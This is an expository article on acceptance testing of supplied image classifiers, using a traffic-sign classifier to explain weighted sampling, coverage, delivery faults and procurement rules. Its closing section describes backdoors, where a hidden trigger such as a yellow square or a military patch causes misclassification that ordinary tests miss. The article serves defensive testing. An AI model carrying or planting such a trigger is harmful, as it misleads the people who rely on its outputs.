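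The rule also assumes that the images are independent. If a car films each sign in 30 consecutive frames, 3,000 frames show only 100 signs. In the worst case, the classifier gets all the frames of a sign right or all of them wrong, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) considers it generally infeasible to collect a random sample of images for testing a vision system. It compares the problem with hardware reliability tests, where engineers pick units at random or nearly so and run them until they fail. A vehicle maker can record images from a test fleet, but the fleet's routes, seasons and drivers will differ somewhat from its customers', so the bound on the failure rate applies only to the fleet's driving.

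### Weighting each failure by how common its kind is

Random sampling spends most of the labelling budget on images that the classifier gets right. A tester can look harder at the difficult kinds and still estimate the failure rate by correcting for the extra attention. Multiplying and dividing each term of *R* by *q*(*x*) gives

*R* = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · fail(*x*)

This is an average over images drawn according to *q*, in which each failure counts *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) times. With *n* images drawn this way, the estimate is

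*R̂* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ fail(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. In *stratified sampling*, the tester divides the images into groups, fixes how many to draw from each, and weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of the images the classifier sees in use.

In the suite drawn half from each group, a rainy-night image has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and any other image has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so one failure on an ordinary image counts as much as 99 on rainy nights. Among 2,000 images, the tester can expect 400 failures on rainy nights and five elsewhere. The weighted estimate is then (400 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98)/2,000 = 0.895%, which is the true rate.

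The table compares three ways of choosing the 2,000 images. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

| Choice of images | Rainy-night images | Expected failures | Share that fail | Weighted estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 20 | 18 | 0.895% | 0.895% | 0.21 points |
| Half from each group | 1,000 | 405 | 20.25% | 0.895% | 0.22 points |
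| Best split | 131 | 62 | 3.1% | 0.895% | 0.17 points |

The half-and-half suite finds the most failures but gives a slightly worse estimate of the failure rate than random sampling, because it includes too few ordinary images. The best split samples each group in proportion to its share of images in use times √(*f*(1 − *f*)), where *f* is the group's failure rate. This split would need about 1,260 labels to estimate the overall rate as well as 2,000 random ones. Testers do not know *f* in advance, so they have to guess it.

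Weighting the failure rates also requires knowing how often each group occurs in use. A tester who knows both failure rates but not the share *w* of rainy nights can say only that the overall rate is 0.5% + *w* × 39.5%. That is 0.54% if *w* is 0.1% and 2.5% if *w* is 5%. Records of when and where the cars drive might narrow this range, but more labels will not.

If the tester never samples rainy nights, *q* is zero for those images and no weight can make up for their absence. The estimate will be 0.495%, based only on the other images. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.495%, if the classifier classifies every rainy-night sign correctly, to 1.495%, if it gets them all wrong.

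To estimate a failure rate, Zhao and colleagues divided the input space into small cells and weighted each cell's failure rate by its probability in use. Where a cell contained no data, its correct label was unknown, so they used the label the classifier itself gave most often in that cell, which can hide an error that fills the whole cell. Each input in their example consisted of only two numbers, and they used 62,500 cells. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 numbers, and dividing each into just two ranges would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, almost all of them empty.

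### Operational testing

In software engineering, *operational testing* estimates how a program will perform in use, while *debug testing* looks for errors. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) applies operational testing to neural networks. It describes a hospital that wants to check a foreign supplier's scan classifier on its own patients. The hospital can collect plenty of scans, but finding the correct label for one may take a biopsy.

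The first method grouped images by the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest softmax score, and sampled more from the low-confidence groups. On ordinary digits, the variance of the estimate was 20% to 38% of that from random sampling. Other networks were then trained on data in which two digits, such as 0 and 8, had swapped labels. These networks made errors with high confidence, and the variance rose to about three times that of random sampling.

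Their second method chose a sample whose activations in the network's last hidden layer were distributed like those of the whole collection. Across 20 experiments, it reduced the variance to between 38% and 71% of random sampling's. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. Guerriero and colleagues later tried it on five networks and found it more precise than random sampling on only two.

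A representative sample of an accurate classifier's images contains few failures, so developers learn little from it. The DeepEST tool instead searches the operational images for failures, then corrects for the bias this introduces. It chooses the first image at random. After that, it makes 80% of its choices using signs of likely failure, such as low confidence, and the rest at random. It records the probability of each choice and uses it to weight the result.

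One network misclassified 132 digits in a collection of 10,000. With 200 labels, the version of DeepEST guided by confidence found 65 of them, compared with about three for random sampling. A version that combined confidence with unusual activations found 24, and its estimate of the failure rate had about a seventeenth of random sampling's mean squared error. On a harder task with 100 classes, the same version's error was about 45% larger than random sampling's.

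*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods, including five new ones. On three digit-classification networks that misclassified about 7% of the images on average, the number of failures in 200 labelled images ranged from 15 with random sampling to 81 with DeepEST. Reading these counts as failure rates would give anything from about 7% to 40% for the same networks and image collection. After weighting, most of the methods estimated accuracy about equally well, but DeepEST and a two-stage method did worse.

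Large weights can make such estimates unstable. Suppose a tester draws images with probability proportional to one minus the classifier's confidence, and this quantity averages 0.1 over the collection. An image with a confidence of 0.999 is then 100 times less likely to be drawn than an average one, so it gets a weight of 100. If it is one of 200 labelled images and is misclassified, it adds 50 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Guerriero and colleagues saw such jumps in the two-stage method whenever it drew an image that was misclassified with high confidence. Drawing single images in proportion to their risk gave steadier estimates and still found 70 failures on digits.

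*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines grouping with weighted sampling inside each group. The method was used with 100 labels to estimate the failure rate of a digit network that was 99.01% accurate. Its mean squared error was about a ninth of random sampling's, and a random sample would need roughly 900 labels to match it. For an 81% accurate network that classified small photographs, the error at 750 labels was lower by a factor of only 1.6, and importance sampling without groups did just as well. The reduction in error is largest where failures are rare and the classifier's scores show where they are.

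Random sampling remains hard to beat when that information is poor. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it had the lowest average error on classification tasks, ahead of four methods designed to estimate accuracy. They report an average error of 22.68 points for DeepEST, but this is unfair to the method because they used the accuracy on its selected images directly as the estimate, apparently without applying its weights. One digit-classification network misclassified about 30% of the images DeepEST selected, compared with 5% of the whole collection, and this difference accounts for nearly all of the 25.6-point error reported for DeepEST on that network.

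The best method also depends on the task. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated such comparisons on 17 language models that classify program code, and only some of the results from image classifiers held. Uncertainty worked well for finding failures, while the models' internal representations gave more reliable accuracy estimates.

### Why generated images have no known frequency

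These methods all choose from images collected in use. Weighting a generated image requires both *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*), and a tester usually has neither. In a genetic search, *q*(*x*) depends on the seed, the random noise, the classifier's scores for all earlier images, and the round in which the search stopped.

*p*(*x*) is even harder to estimate. An autoencoder can estimate only how typical an image is of the photographs used to train it. Zhao and colleagues note that developers usually collect balanced training data so that the classifier will do well on every class. A sign that drivers see daily and one they see once a year may each have 1,000 training photographs, so the autoencoder will treat them as equally common. Text-to-image models also distort frequencies, as when Imagen generates many blue crayfish.

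Instead of the probability of each image, a tester can use the probability of each kind of image. Driving records might show that 1% of signs appear on rainy nights. The tester could generate images of signs on rainy nights without searching for failures, measure the failure rate on them, and multiply it by 1% to get how much rainy nights add to the overall failure rate. This works only if the classifier fails equally often on generated and real images. For ResNet50 on images of flies, an estimate from Imagen's pictures would have been about 17 times too low.

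The generator may also be unable to draw some images that occur in use. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023), which tests classifiers on generated images, acknowledges that the choice of generator limits the images' quality and diversity. If a generator never draws headlight glare on a wet sign, *q* is zero for such images, no matter how many other images the tester generates.

### Whether counts can still rank classifiers

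Of two classifiers given the same test, the one with more failures can still have the lower failure rate in use. Suppose classifier A has the failure rates used so far, 40% on rainy nights and 0.5% elsewhere, and classifier B fails on 10% of rainy-night images and 1% of the others. On the half-and-half suite of 2,000 images, A fails about 405 times and B about 110. In use, where 1% of images show rainy nights, A fails on 0.895% of images and B on 1.09%, so B makes more errors overall. A buyer might still prefer B if errors on rainy nights are more dangerous.

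Unequal search budgets make the comparison worse, and dividing the count by the number of labels does not correct for them. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that between 65% and 84% of failures were found in the first 9% to 31% of the labelling budget. Suppose a tester finds 70 failures with the first 200 labels and 30 with the next 800. The yield is 35% if the tester stops at 200 labels and 10% at 1,000. AdaStop stops labelling when the estimated chance that the next label reveals a failure drops below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding a failure. If a label costs $2 and finding a failure is worth $40, the threshold is 5%. Two companies that value failures differently would therefore report different counts for the same classifier.

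A test suite built from one classifier's failures is biased against that classifier when used to compare it with another. Suppose classifiers A and B each misclassify 100 of 10,000 images, and 50 of those images are the same. A suite made of A's failures gives A an accuracy of 0% and B 50%. A suite made of B's failures reverses these scores, although the two classifiers are equally accurate on the 10,000 images. Wiles and colleagues tested a second ResNet50 on the first one's failures, and the second had a similar advantage.

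The bias also affects comparisons between classifiers that played no part in building the suite. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used one model to filter out easy examples from language tasks and tested other models on what remained. Such a set can be unfairly hard for a model built on the same pretrained network as the filter. With the strongest filter, all the models scored between 35% and 45% on two of the datasets, close enough that a few examples could change the ranking. A supplier whose classifier resembles the one used to build a suite would be at a similar disadvantage.

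A fixed set of photographs can favour some classifiers, which is one reason *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* generates new images for each classifier it tests. Searching for each classifier's failures separately removes the bias that comes from reusing the failures found in the first one. But the generator may still be better at exposing one classifier's weaknesses than another's.

Counts can also rise because a generator produces near-copies of the same failure. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, reviewed 30 software-engineering papers and judged that 16 relied on unsuitable measures. One such measure was the number of misclassified examples, which anyone can increase by making tiny changes to a failure already found. None of the 30 papers combined standard measures of a model's performance with checks of the generated images' labels and distribution.

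Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for repeated mistakes by clustering similar failures. On a collection of digit images, half of them adversarial, selecting images by how unusual their activations were yielded only misclassified images, 125 on average, which formed about seven clusters. Random selection found only 61 failures, but they formed about 11 clusters and so covered more kinds of mistake.

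A better comparison starts from seeds drawn at random from the images the classifiers process in use. The tester runs the same search on each classifier from the same seeds, and people check the reported failures. The share of seeds with a confirmed failure nearby is a true rate, but it measures how often an image in use is close to one the classifier gets wrong. A classifier could get every image in use right and still have a failing input near each one.

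### Neuron coverage and test adequacy

*Test adequacy* means that a test set is thorough enough for people to trust a good result on it. Neuron coverage, introduced with DeepXplore, was meant to measure this. If high-coverage test sets revealed most failures, a tester could trust a classifier that misclassified few images in one.

Coverage does not measure how often images occur. Li and colleagues show that maximising structural coverage is equivalent to matching a distribution in which every activation pattern is equally likely. A suite chosen this way gives a pattern that occurs once a year the same weight as one that occurs every minute. They also point out that a few inputs can reach high neuron coverage, after which more tests barely change the score.

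Coverage is also a poor guide to failures. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) cites three earlier studies that found no significant correlation between neuron or layer coverage and the number of misclassified inputs or faults in a test set. Zhang and colleagues' coverage-based selection picked 125 images from the half-adversarial digits, and on average fewer than two of them were failures. A tester relying on those images would have estimated the network's accuracy at about 98%, when it was actually 50%.

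Other adequacy scores work better after calibration. One is the *mutation score*. To compute it, a program makes many slightly altered copies of the network and counts how many the test set distinguishes from the original. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that the score was related to the share of known faults a test set detects, but the relationship differed between networks. They therefore fitted a separate curve to each network, using its training data. The curves predicted the share of faults detected with an average error of about nine percentage points.

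Predicting the share of a network's faults that a test set will detect requires the weights and training data, which a buyer often lacks. Even with that prediction, a tester needs images from actual use to estimate the failure rate, because a set that detects 90% of the faults may miss one that affects every evening commute.

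## Testing a supplied classifier before accepting it

The network is only one part of the product that the vehicle maker installs in its cars. Before planning a test, the vehicle maker needs to know what the supplier will deliver and what it can still change after delivery.

### What the supplier delivers

A delivery normally contains the network's weights, the preprocessing code, some thresholds and a *runtime*, the software that runs the network on the car's chip. A threshold might blank the dashboard display whenever the highest softmax score is below 0.8. Lowering it to 0.6 changes no weights, but the unit then names more signs and gets more of them wrong. The contract has to state whether a blank display counts as a failure. If blank displays don't count, a supplier can remove most errors by raising the threshold until the unit seldom names a sign.

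| Form of delivery | What the buyer can examine | What can change after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and thresholds as files | Every stage from picture to answer, including gradients | Nothing, if the buyer installs the same files |
| Sealed unit | The displayed label, sometimes the scores | Anything that a software update replaces |
| Remote service | The answers the service returns | Everything, without notice |

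HyNeA needs gradients, so the vehicle maker could use it only if it had the classifier's files. The maker could still use ARGUS to test a sealed unit that outputs only a label, but would need to do some engineering to get the images into the unit. Feeding stored images into the camera's cable tests everything after the camera, while pointing the camera at a screen adds flicker and reflections that real road signs don't have.

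### Faults outside the weights

Preprocessing in the car has to match preprocessing in training. Some image libraries store each pixel's values in the order red, green, blue, and others in the order blue, green, red. If the delivered code assumes the wrong order, a red pixel from the rim of a speed-limit sign, with values (200, 30, 30), reaches the network as a strong blue, (30, 30, 200). German signs use red rims for prohibitions and blue discs for instructions. The network may still read most clear signs correctly because the digits keep their shape, so the fault may lower accuracy only slightly.

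Resizing can go wrong in a similar way. Halving a picture's width and height turns each block of four pixels into one. Some routines average the four, and others keep the top-left pixel. Averaging turns a vertical black line one pixel wide on a white background grey. Keeping the top-left pixel leaves the line black or deletes it, depending on which column it falls in, and a missing line can turn an 8 into a 3.

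Chips in cars often store numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 to save memory and time. Suppose 8-bit storage allows only multiples of 0.05. Outputs of 3.02 for "30 km/h" and 2.99 for "80 km/h" then both become 3.00, and the answer depends on which class the program lists first. Rounding in earlier layers can shift the outputs further.

To find such faults, the buyer asks for the supplier's *reference build*, the version on which the supplier measured its own accuracy, and runs the same images through both versions. If the buyer has access to the files, it first compares the arrays of numbers that enter the two networks. If these differ, the fault is in the preprocessing. If they match but the outputs differ by more than rounding explains, the fault is in the runtime or the weights. If the outputs match and the unit still displays a different sign, someone has changed a threshold or the list of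 class names. Some faults are easier to see with artificial pictures, such as a plain red square for swapped colours, stripes one pixel wide for a different resizing routine, and a large letter F for mirroring.

With a sealed unit, the buyer can compare only the final labels, but this still limits how much worse the delivered version can be. Let *D* be the share of images on which the two versions give different labels. Then

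|failure rate of delivered version − failure rate of reference build| ≤ *D*

because wherever the labels agree, both versions are right or both are wrong. The comparison needs no correct labels, so the vehicle maker can run it on 20,000 unlabelled pictures from its own cars. Suppose the versions disagree on 60 of them, or 0.3%. People then label those 60 pictures and find that the reference build was right on 52, the delivered version on 5 and neither on 3. The delivered version makes 47 more errors, which adds 0.235 percentage points to its failure rate. If most of the 52 show small, distant signs, the resizing routine is the likely cause.

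As with DeepXplore, errors common to both versions go unnoticed. If the supplier mislabelled a class of sign in its training data, both versions will give the same wrong answer.

### From a passed test to a deployed classifier

The vehicle maker wants to conclude from a passed test that the classifier is good enough for its cars. This follows only if the test images cover the intended use, the supplier has not seen them, the maker set its criteria before the test, and the tested version is the one that goes into the cars.

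Coverage depends on the rest of the car as well as on the roads. If the program that crops the signs often cuts off an edge, a test on neatly hand-cropped signs doesn't measure how well the classifier will work in the car. The same problem arises when the company changes its camera or starts selling the car in Norway.

A supplier that has seen the test images can train on them. The images can also leak in less obvious ways. The supplier may have bought the same public collection of photographs, or its engineers may have watched an earlier demonstration that used part of the suite.

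If the vehicle maker chooses its criteria after seeing the results, it can nearly always find some that the classifier meets. For example, a manager facing a launch date may decide that the classifier doesn't need to work in snow. However, criteria chosen early are often poor. The US defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office learned this while helping military programmes with their tests, and its *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* warns that a team's starting metrics will not be the right ones for the system. The vehicle maker can therefore run a trial first, revise its criteria, and fix them before the acceptance test, which uses none of the trial images.

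To confirm that the cars contain the tested version, the company can record a *cryptographic hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and then check the hashes on units picked from the production line. The hashes would still match if a new chip rounded numbers differently, so the company needs to repeat the comparison with the reference build after a hardware change.

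### An acceptance plan for the traffic-sign classifier

Suppose the contract requires that the classifier misread at most 0.5% of the signs that the cars meet. The vehicle maker records 12,000 signs at random on its customers' usual kinds of route, using one picture of each physical sign so that the results are independent. It divides them into four blocks of 3,000, one for the trial run and one for each of up to three acceptance attempts. The table gives the criteria for one attempt.

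| Test | Images | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the reference build | 20,000 unlabelled pictures | At most 20 different labels |
| All errors | 3,000 random signs | At most 7 |
| Severe errors | The same 3,000 signs | None |
| Known difficulties | 200 generated images of each of 20 kinds | At most 7 confirmed failures per kind, or a pass on photographs |
| Search for failing inputs | 100 random signs as seeds | None; the results suggest further kinds to test |

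The limit of seven errors allows for luck. A classifier that misclassifies 0.5% of signs would make about 15 errors in 3,000, and it has a 1.8% chance of making seven or fewer. Over three attempts, that chance rises to about 5%, even if the supplier changes nothing in between, and with unlimited attempts almost any supplier would eventually pass. A classifier that misclassifies 0.2% of signs has a 74% chance of meeting this criterion on the first attempt and a 98% chance of meeting it at least once in three.

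The severity of an error depends on what the car does with the classifier's answer. A car that reads a 30 sign as an 80 may drive much too fast in a village, and one that reads an 80 as a 30 may brake on an open road with traffic behind it. Confusing two parking signs changes only the display. The company might call the first two errors severe and the third minor. It has to decide this before the test, with people who know how the car uses the sign.

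Allowing no severe errors is a demanding criterion. If the true rate of severe errors is above 0.14%, the classifier has less than a 5% chance of passing at any of the three attempts. But to have a 95% chance of passing at the first, it must make a severe error on fewer than about one sign in 58,000. Allowing one severe error among 4,400 signs protects the buyer about as well, and the supplier then needs a rate of only about one in 12,000 for the same chance of passing. However, people must label 1,400 more pictures at each attempt.

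A random sample of sign pictures includes few with snow or low sun, so the generated suite covers those conditions separately. The company lists 20 kinds of picture, based on accident reports, driver complaints and its engineers' concerns. It generates 200 images of each kind from different seeds, without searching for failures, so that it can measure a failure rate. People check every reported failure and a sample of the images on which the classifier kept its answer, since the correct label may have changed in those images.

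A kind of picture with an ordinary failure rate of 1% has about a 0.1% chance of producing eight or more failures in 200 pictures. Across 20 such kinds, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2%. A kind with a failure rate of 10% will almost certainly produce at least eight failures, and one with a rate of 5% will do so nearly four times out of five.

The company should not immediately reject a classifier that goes over the limit on generated images, because the fault may lie in the generator. The company can mount tilted signs on its test track, take 200 photographs of them at dusk, and apply the same limit. If the classifier fails on those too, the supplier has to repair it. Some conditions, such as a rare kind of storm damage, are hard to stage, so the contract has to state beforehand whether generated images are enough for them.

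The search for failing inputs has no pass criterion of its own. Generators find failures near many seeds in almost every classifier, so a rule that allowed no failures would reject almost every product on the market. Instead, people look for patterns in the confirmed failures. If several show a shadow across the number, the company generates 200 such images without searching for failures and measures the failure rate on them. Any kind of image added this way belongs in the criteria for the next attempt, because the company hadn't set a criterion for it before this one.

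### Repairs and updates

Suppose the classifier fails on 30 km/h signs in low sun. The vehicle maker describes the weakness to the supplier and hands over some of the failing images, so that the supplier can repair the classifier. The maker keeps the other images, the seeds and the generator's settings to itself. After the repair, the maker tests the classifier on new images of the same kind, made from new seeds and with a second generator. It also tests on new photographs from the test track and on the next block of 3,000 random signs. The maker uses the random signs to check whether the repair has made the classifier worse on other signs.

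Running the whole plan after every monthly update would cost too much. A cheaper method is to run the old and new versions on the same 20,000 pictures and have people label only those on which the answers differ. If the versions disagree on 100 pictures, people might find the new version right on 70, the old one right on 20 and neither right on 10. The new version would then make 50 fewer errors overall, which lowers the error rate by 0.25 percentage points. The 20 new errors still deserve attention, because if all 20 pictures show signs that end a speed limit, the update has introduced a weakness.

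Small changes can add up, so the company should compare each update with both the previous version and the one it originally accepted. If the answers differ on more than an agreed share of pictures, or if the supplier has switched to a different chip or network design, the company should repeat the full test plan.

A supplier can change a remote service between tests without announcing it. The buyer can detect this by sending the same 500 pictures every week. If an update changes 1% of all answers, the chance that all 500 answers stay the same is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If it changes only 0.1% of answers, the chance of missing it is 61%. Changes are easier to detect if the service returns scores, because even a slight shift in the scores reveals an update. The buyer should use these pictures only for this purpose, since the supplier receives them every week.

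### Suppliers that train to the suite

A common objection to acceptance tests is that suppliers will train for them, which raises scores while the cars misread as many signs as before. Keeping the tests secret delays this, but suppliers learn something about them from every result.

The harm depends on what the supplier learns about the test. If it learns that the test includes low sun and collects thousands of photographs taken in low sun, the classifier should get better at reading signs in that light, as the vehicle maker wanted. But if the supplier gets the test images, the classifier can simply memorise them. The vehicle maker can therefore publish most of the kinds of picture it will test and keep the images secret. It should also keep a few kinds unpublished, because a supplier that knows the full list has little reason to work on any other conditions.

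The company can also check whether a supplier has trained on old test images. After the supplier repairs the classifier, the company tests it on the old suite and on a new suite with the same kinds of images. If the classifier gets 1 of 200 old images wrong and 16 of 200 new ones, it has probably memorized the old images without learning to classify that kind of sign.

New images are a weaker safeguard against training for the test if the supplier uses the same generator, which is another reason to include photographs and images from a second generator. The random signs are the hardest part of the test to train for, because the supplier must build a classifier that reads road signs well to do well on new pictures from the road.

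If the buyer keeps the test images secret, the supplier cannot dispute wrong labels on them. The buyer can release each block of images after using it to decide whether to accept the classifier, or pay an independent laboratory to hold the suite and settle disputes. If the classifier runs as a remote service, the images stay secret only until the first test, because every image passes through the supplier's computers.

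The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many US federal agencies, considered secret tests for language models in a draft contract clause that it revised in June 2026. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the draft let the government run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose to the contractor in advance. The final clause became mandatory on 19 October 2026 and, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), keeps the government's right to evaluate language models for unsolicited ideological content. The draft covered only contracts in which a language model processes government data (PilieroMazza, 2026), so it would not have applied to an image classifier.

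### Test tools for US military vision models

CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme develops software for testing AI models across the defence department. It began with image classification and object detection. According to CDAO, military testers lacked experience with AI, struggled to use the same tools in different programmes, and had few ways to reproduce realistic operating conditions.

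The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) addresses the last of these problems. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) describes it as an open-source tool that changes existing images to imitate a particular sensor. The new images are therefore close to ones whose labels the tester already knows. The tester chooses the effect, so NRTK is closer to the vehicle maker's list of 20 kinds than to a search guided by the classifier's scores. It would be useful if the supplier had trained its network on pictures from one camera and the car used another. The altered images need the usual label checks. Kitware, which develops NRTK, is also exploring whether maps of the pixels that influenced an answer can help explain failures found with NRTK.

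HEART, another JATIC library, covers deliberate attacks with a selection of methods from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public collection of adversarial attacks and defences. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* sorts the methods by the type of change, by black-box or white-box access, and by whether someone could make the change to a physical object. Someone could put a sticker on a real road sign, for example, but adjusting every pixel is possible only in a stored picture. HEART's attacks search for misclassified inputs close to correctly classified ones, like the pixel-based methods that researchers have studied since 2013.

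CDAO's early 2024 list of JATIC tools includes no generator that searches a latent space, but it does include RealLabel, which uses models' predictions to find probable labeling mistakes in a dataset. Kitware and CDAO describe the software publicly but give no results from using it on a particular military classifier, so outsiders can run the tools but don't know what tests with them have revealed about military classifiers.

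CDAO's guidance divides testing into four parts: the model, the system that contains it, the people who use it, and complete missions against realistic opponents. JATIC covers only the model. Swapped colours or a wrong threshold could go unnoticed in model tests and appear only in system tests, which check whether the model works reliably inside the larger system. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, also covers these frameworks and treats such testing as a continuum.

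CDAO's advice on test data supports the plan to hold back blocks of images. CDAO tells testers to save data for later because they will almost certainly divide it wrongly the first time. The advice doesn't include a general answer to how much testing is enough, a question CDAO says AI makes harder.

### Choosing vision suppliers for unmanned vehicles

In September 2025, US Special Operations Command invited companies to submit vision models for its unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. The models had to find and classify objects, which is harder than classifying a sign that another program has already cropped out. Under the criteria published in SOFWERX's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems*, models were to score above 85% on precision, recall and F1. F1, also called the F-measure, always lies between precision and recall, so a model that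 exceeds 85% on both also exceeds it on F1.

The criteria don't specify how many objects to test or under what conditions to measure the scores. On 100 objects, a model with a true recall of 85% would find 90 or more about one time in ten. A model could also pass despite very poor results in fog if most of the pictures show clear weather.

The assessment had some strengths that many commercial buyers lack. The command planned to test the selected models itself, on the same pipeline, and compare them. Suppliers had to deliver their models in a government-specified format, together with their training and test data. Evaluators could then check whether test images had leaked into the training data, or whether it lacked pictures of rough seas.

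The Department of Defense's *Computer Vision Inference Engine & Model Training for UMS* (2025) scheduled the pipeline tests for 2 to 4 December and private discussions of the results with each supplier a week later. The evaluators were to run each model with its "associated data". If that meant test images from the supplier, the supplier had already seen them, and scores could not be compared across suppliers.

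The published criteria do not require tests on generated images close to correctly classified ones. Suppliers had to describe how their systems perform in different weather and light, and how they protect against adversarial attacks, but a description is much weaker evidence than a test. The programme's interest in generated images was in using them for training. SOFWERX's *Synthetic Data Generation for Computer Vision (CV) Model Development* later invited companies to supply artificial images of rare events.

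SOFWERX's *Computer Vision Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment Event* (2025) reports 100 submissions, from which 12 companies' technologies advanced to presentations. It confirms that the evaluators ran the models but gives no scores, so the public cannot tell how well any of them performed. The assessment was meant to choose partners for about 12 months of further development, so it did not need to be as strict as a final acceptance test.

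### US rules for federal buyers

A 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-21, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. The rules are strictest for *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deploying it. If the agency has no access to the code, model or data, it must test in other ways, such as sending queries and observing the answers, or giving test data to the supplier and receiving the results.

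A supplier that receives the test images can train on them later, correct the classifier's answers by hand, or run a better version of the classifier than the one it will deliver. OMB tells agencies to check that suppliers do not train on test data. An agency that sends out its images should therefore not reuse them, and should hold back others for the next test.

OMB director Russell Vought issued separate rules for buying AI in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires agencies to test proposed products, as far as practicable, before awarding a contract. For its own evaluations, an agency must use data it has defined. The data should resemble what the system will encounter in use, and the supplier should not have access to it. These rules closely match two of the vehicle maker's premises.

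Contracts must give agencies the means to test a product regularly, and suppliers must provide the necessary access and time. Agencies may let suppliers run the tests, but must then monitor them closely and require results detailed enough for others to reproduce, if practicable. Contracts must also forbid suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent, which should protect secret test images sent to a remote service. For updates, Vought only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one falls short.

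Neither memorandum sets a sample size, a maximum failure rate or a rule for generated images. An agency could meet the testing requirement with 50 clear photographs if it judged them close enough to actual use. M-25-21 also allows limited pilots without the full set of safeguards, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. M-25-22 does not apply to national security systems, so it probably would not cover the military's unmanned vehicles. It also excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors.

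M-25-21 was still in use in 2026. In *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB refers agencies to it and tells them to list AI systems they are in the process of buying. The vehicle maker is a private company, so none of these rules bind it, but it could copy the contract terms.

### European law and international standards

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply high-risk systems. Under Article 15, such systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, these requirements are currently due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to safety-related AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

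The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites late technical standards as one reason for the changes. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. A system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A buyer who signs a contract in 2027 may therefore receive a product that Article 15 does not cover, and retraining it later could cause a dispute over whether its design has changed significantly.

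The amendment also narrows "safety component" to AI that the supplier intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A classifier that stops a lift door from closing on someone's arm would qualify, but one that only counts passengers to shorten waiting times would not. Road vehicles are in a separate part of Annex I, to which Article 15 does not apply directly. Instead, EU officials must take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for approving vehicles.

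In the instructions for use, suppliers have to state their system's accuracy and the metrics they used, so a buyer can check the stated figure against its own random sample. But the article does not define an appropriate level of accuracy, and it leaves the European Commission and other organisations to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. If a supplier declared 99% accuracy on clear daytime pictures, the buyer would still need to know how accurate the system is at night.

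The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists several relevant documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. TS 4213 gives an overview of statistical metrics for classification, TS 25058 gives guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems, and TR 24029 covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. A replacement for TS 4213, still a draft when the institute compiled its list, extends the metrics to other tasks, including recommendation.

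ISO publishes a technical specification (TS) when a subject is not ready for a full standard, and a technical report (TR) to provide information without requirements. A vehicle maker can cite TS 4213 in a contract so that both sides calculate recall the same way, but it still has to decide how many misread signs to allow and which of them count as severe.

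## Hidden behaviour that nearby tests miss

A classifier can meet every criterion in the vehicle maker's acceptance plan and still misread a sign whenever an attacker wants it to. A *backdoor*, or trojan, is behaviour that someone hides in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs but labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it has a yellow square on it.

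An ordinary weakness arises by accident, and a buyer can find it by collecting more images of the right kind. With a backdoor, an attacker chooses the trigger that causes the errors. The *TrojAI* page describes a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It explains that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would notice the errors. The buyer's photographs will therefore probably not include it, and the classifier's accuracy on them will look normal. The trigger can also be an ordinary object that appears only when the attacker wants it to, such as a military patch that makes a classifier label a soldier as a civilian.

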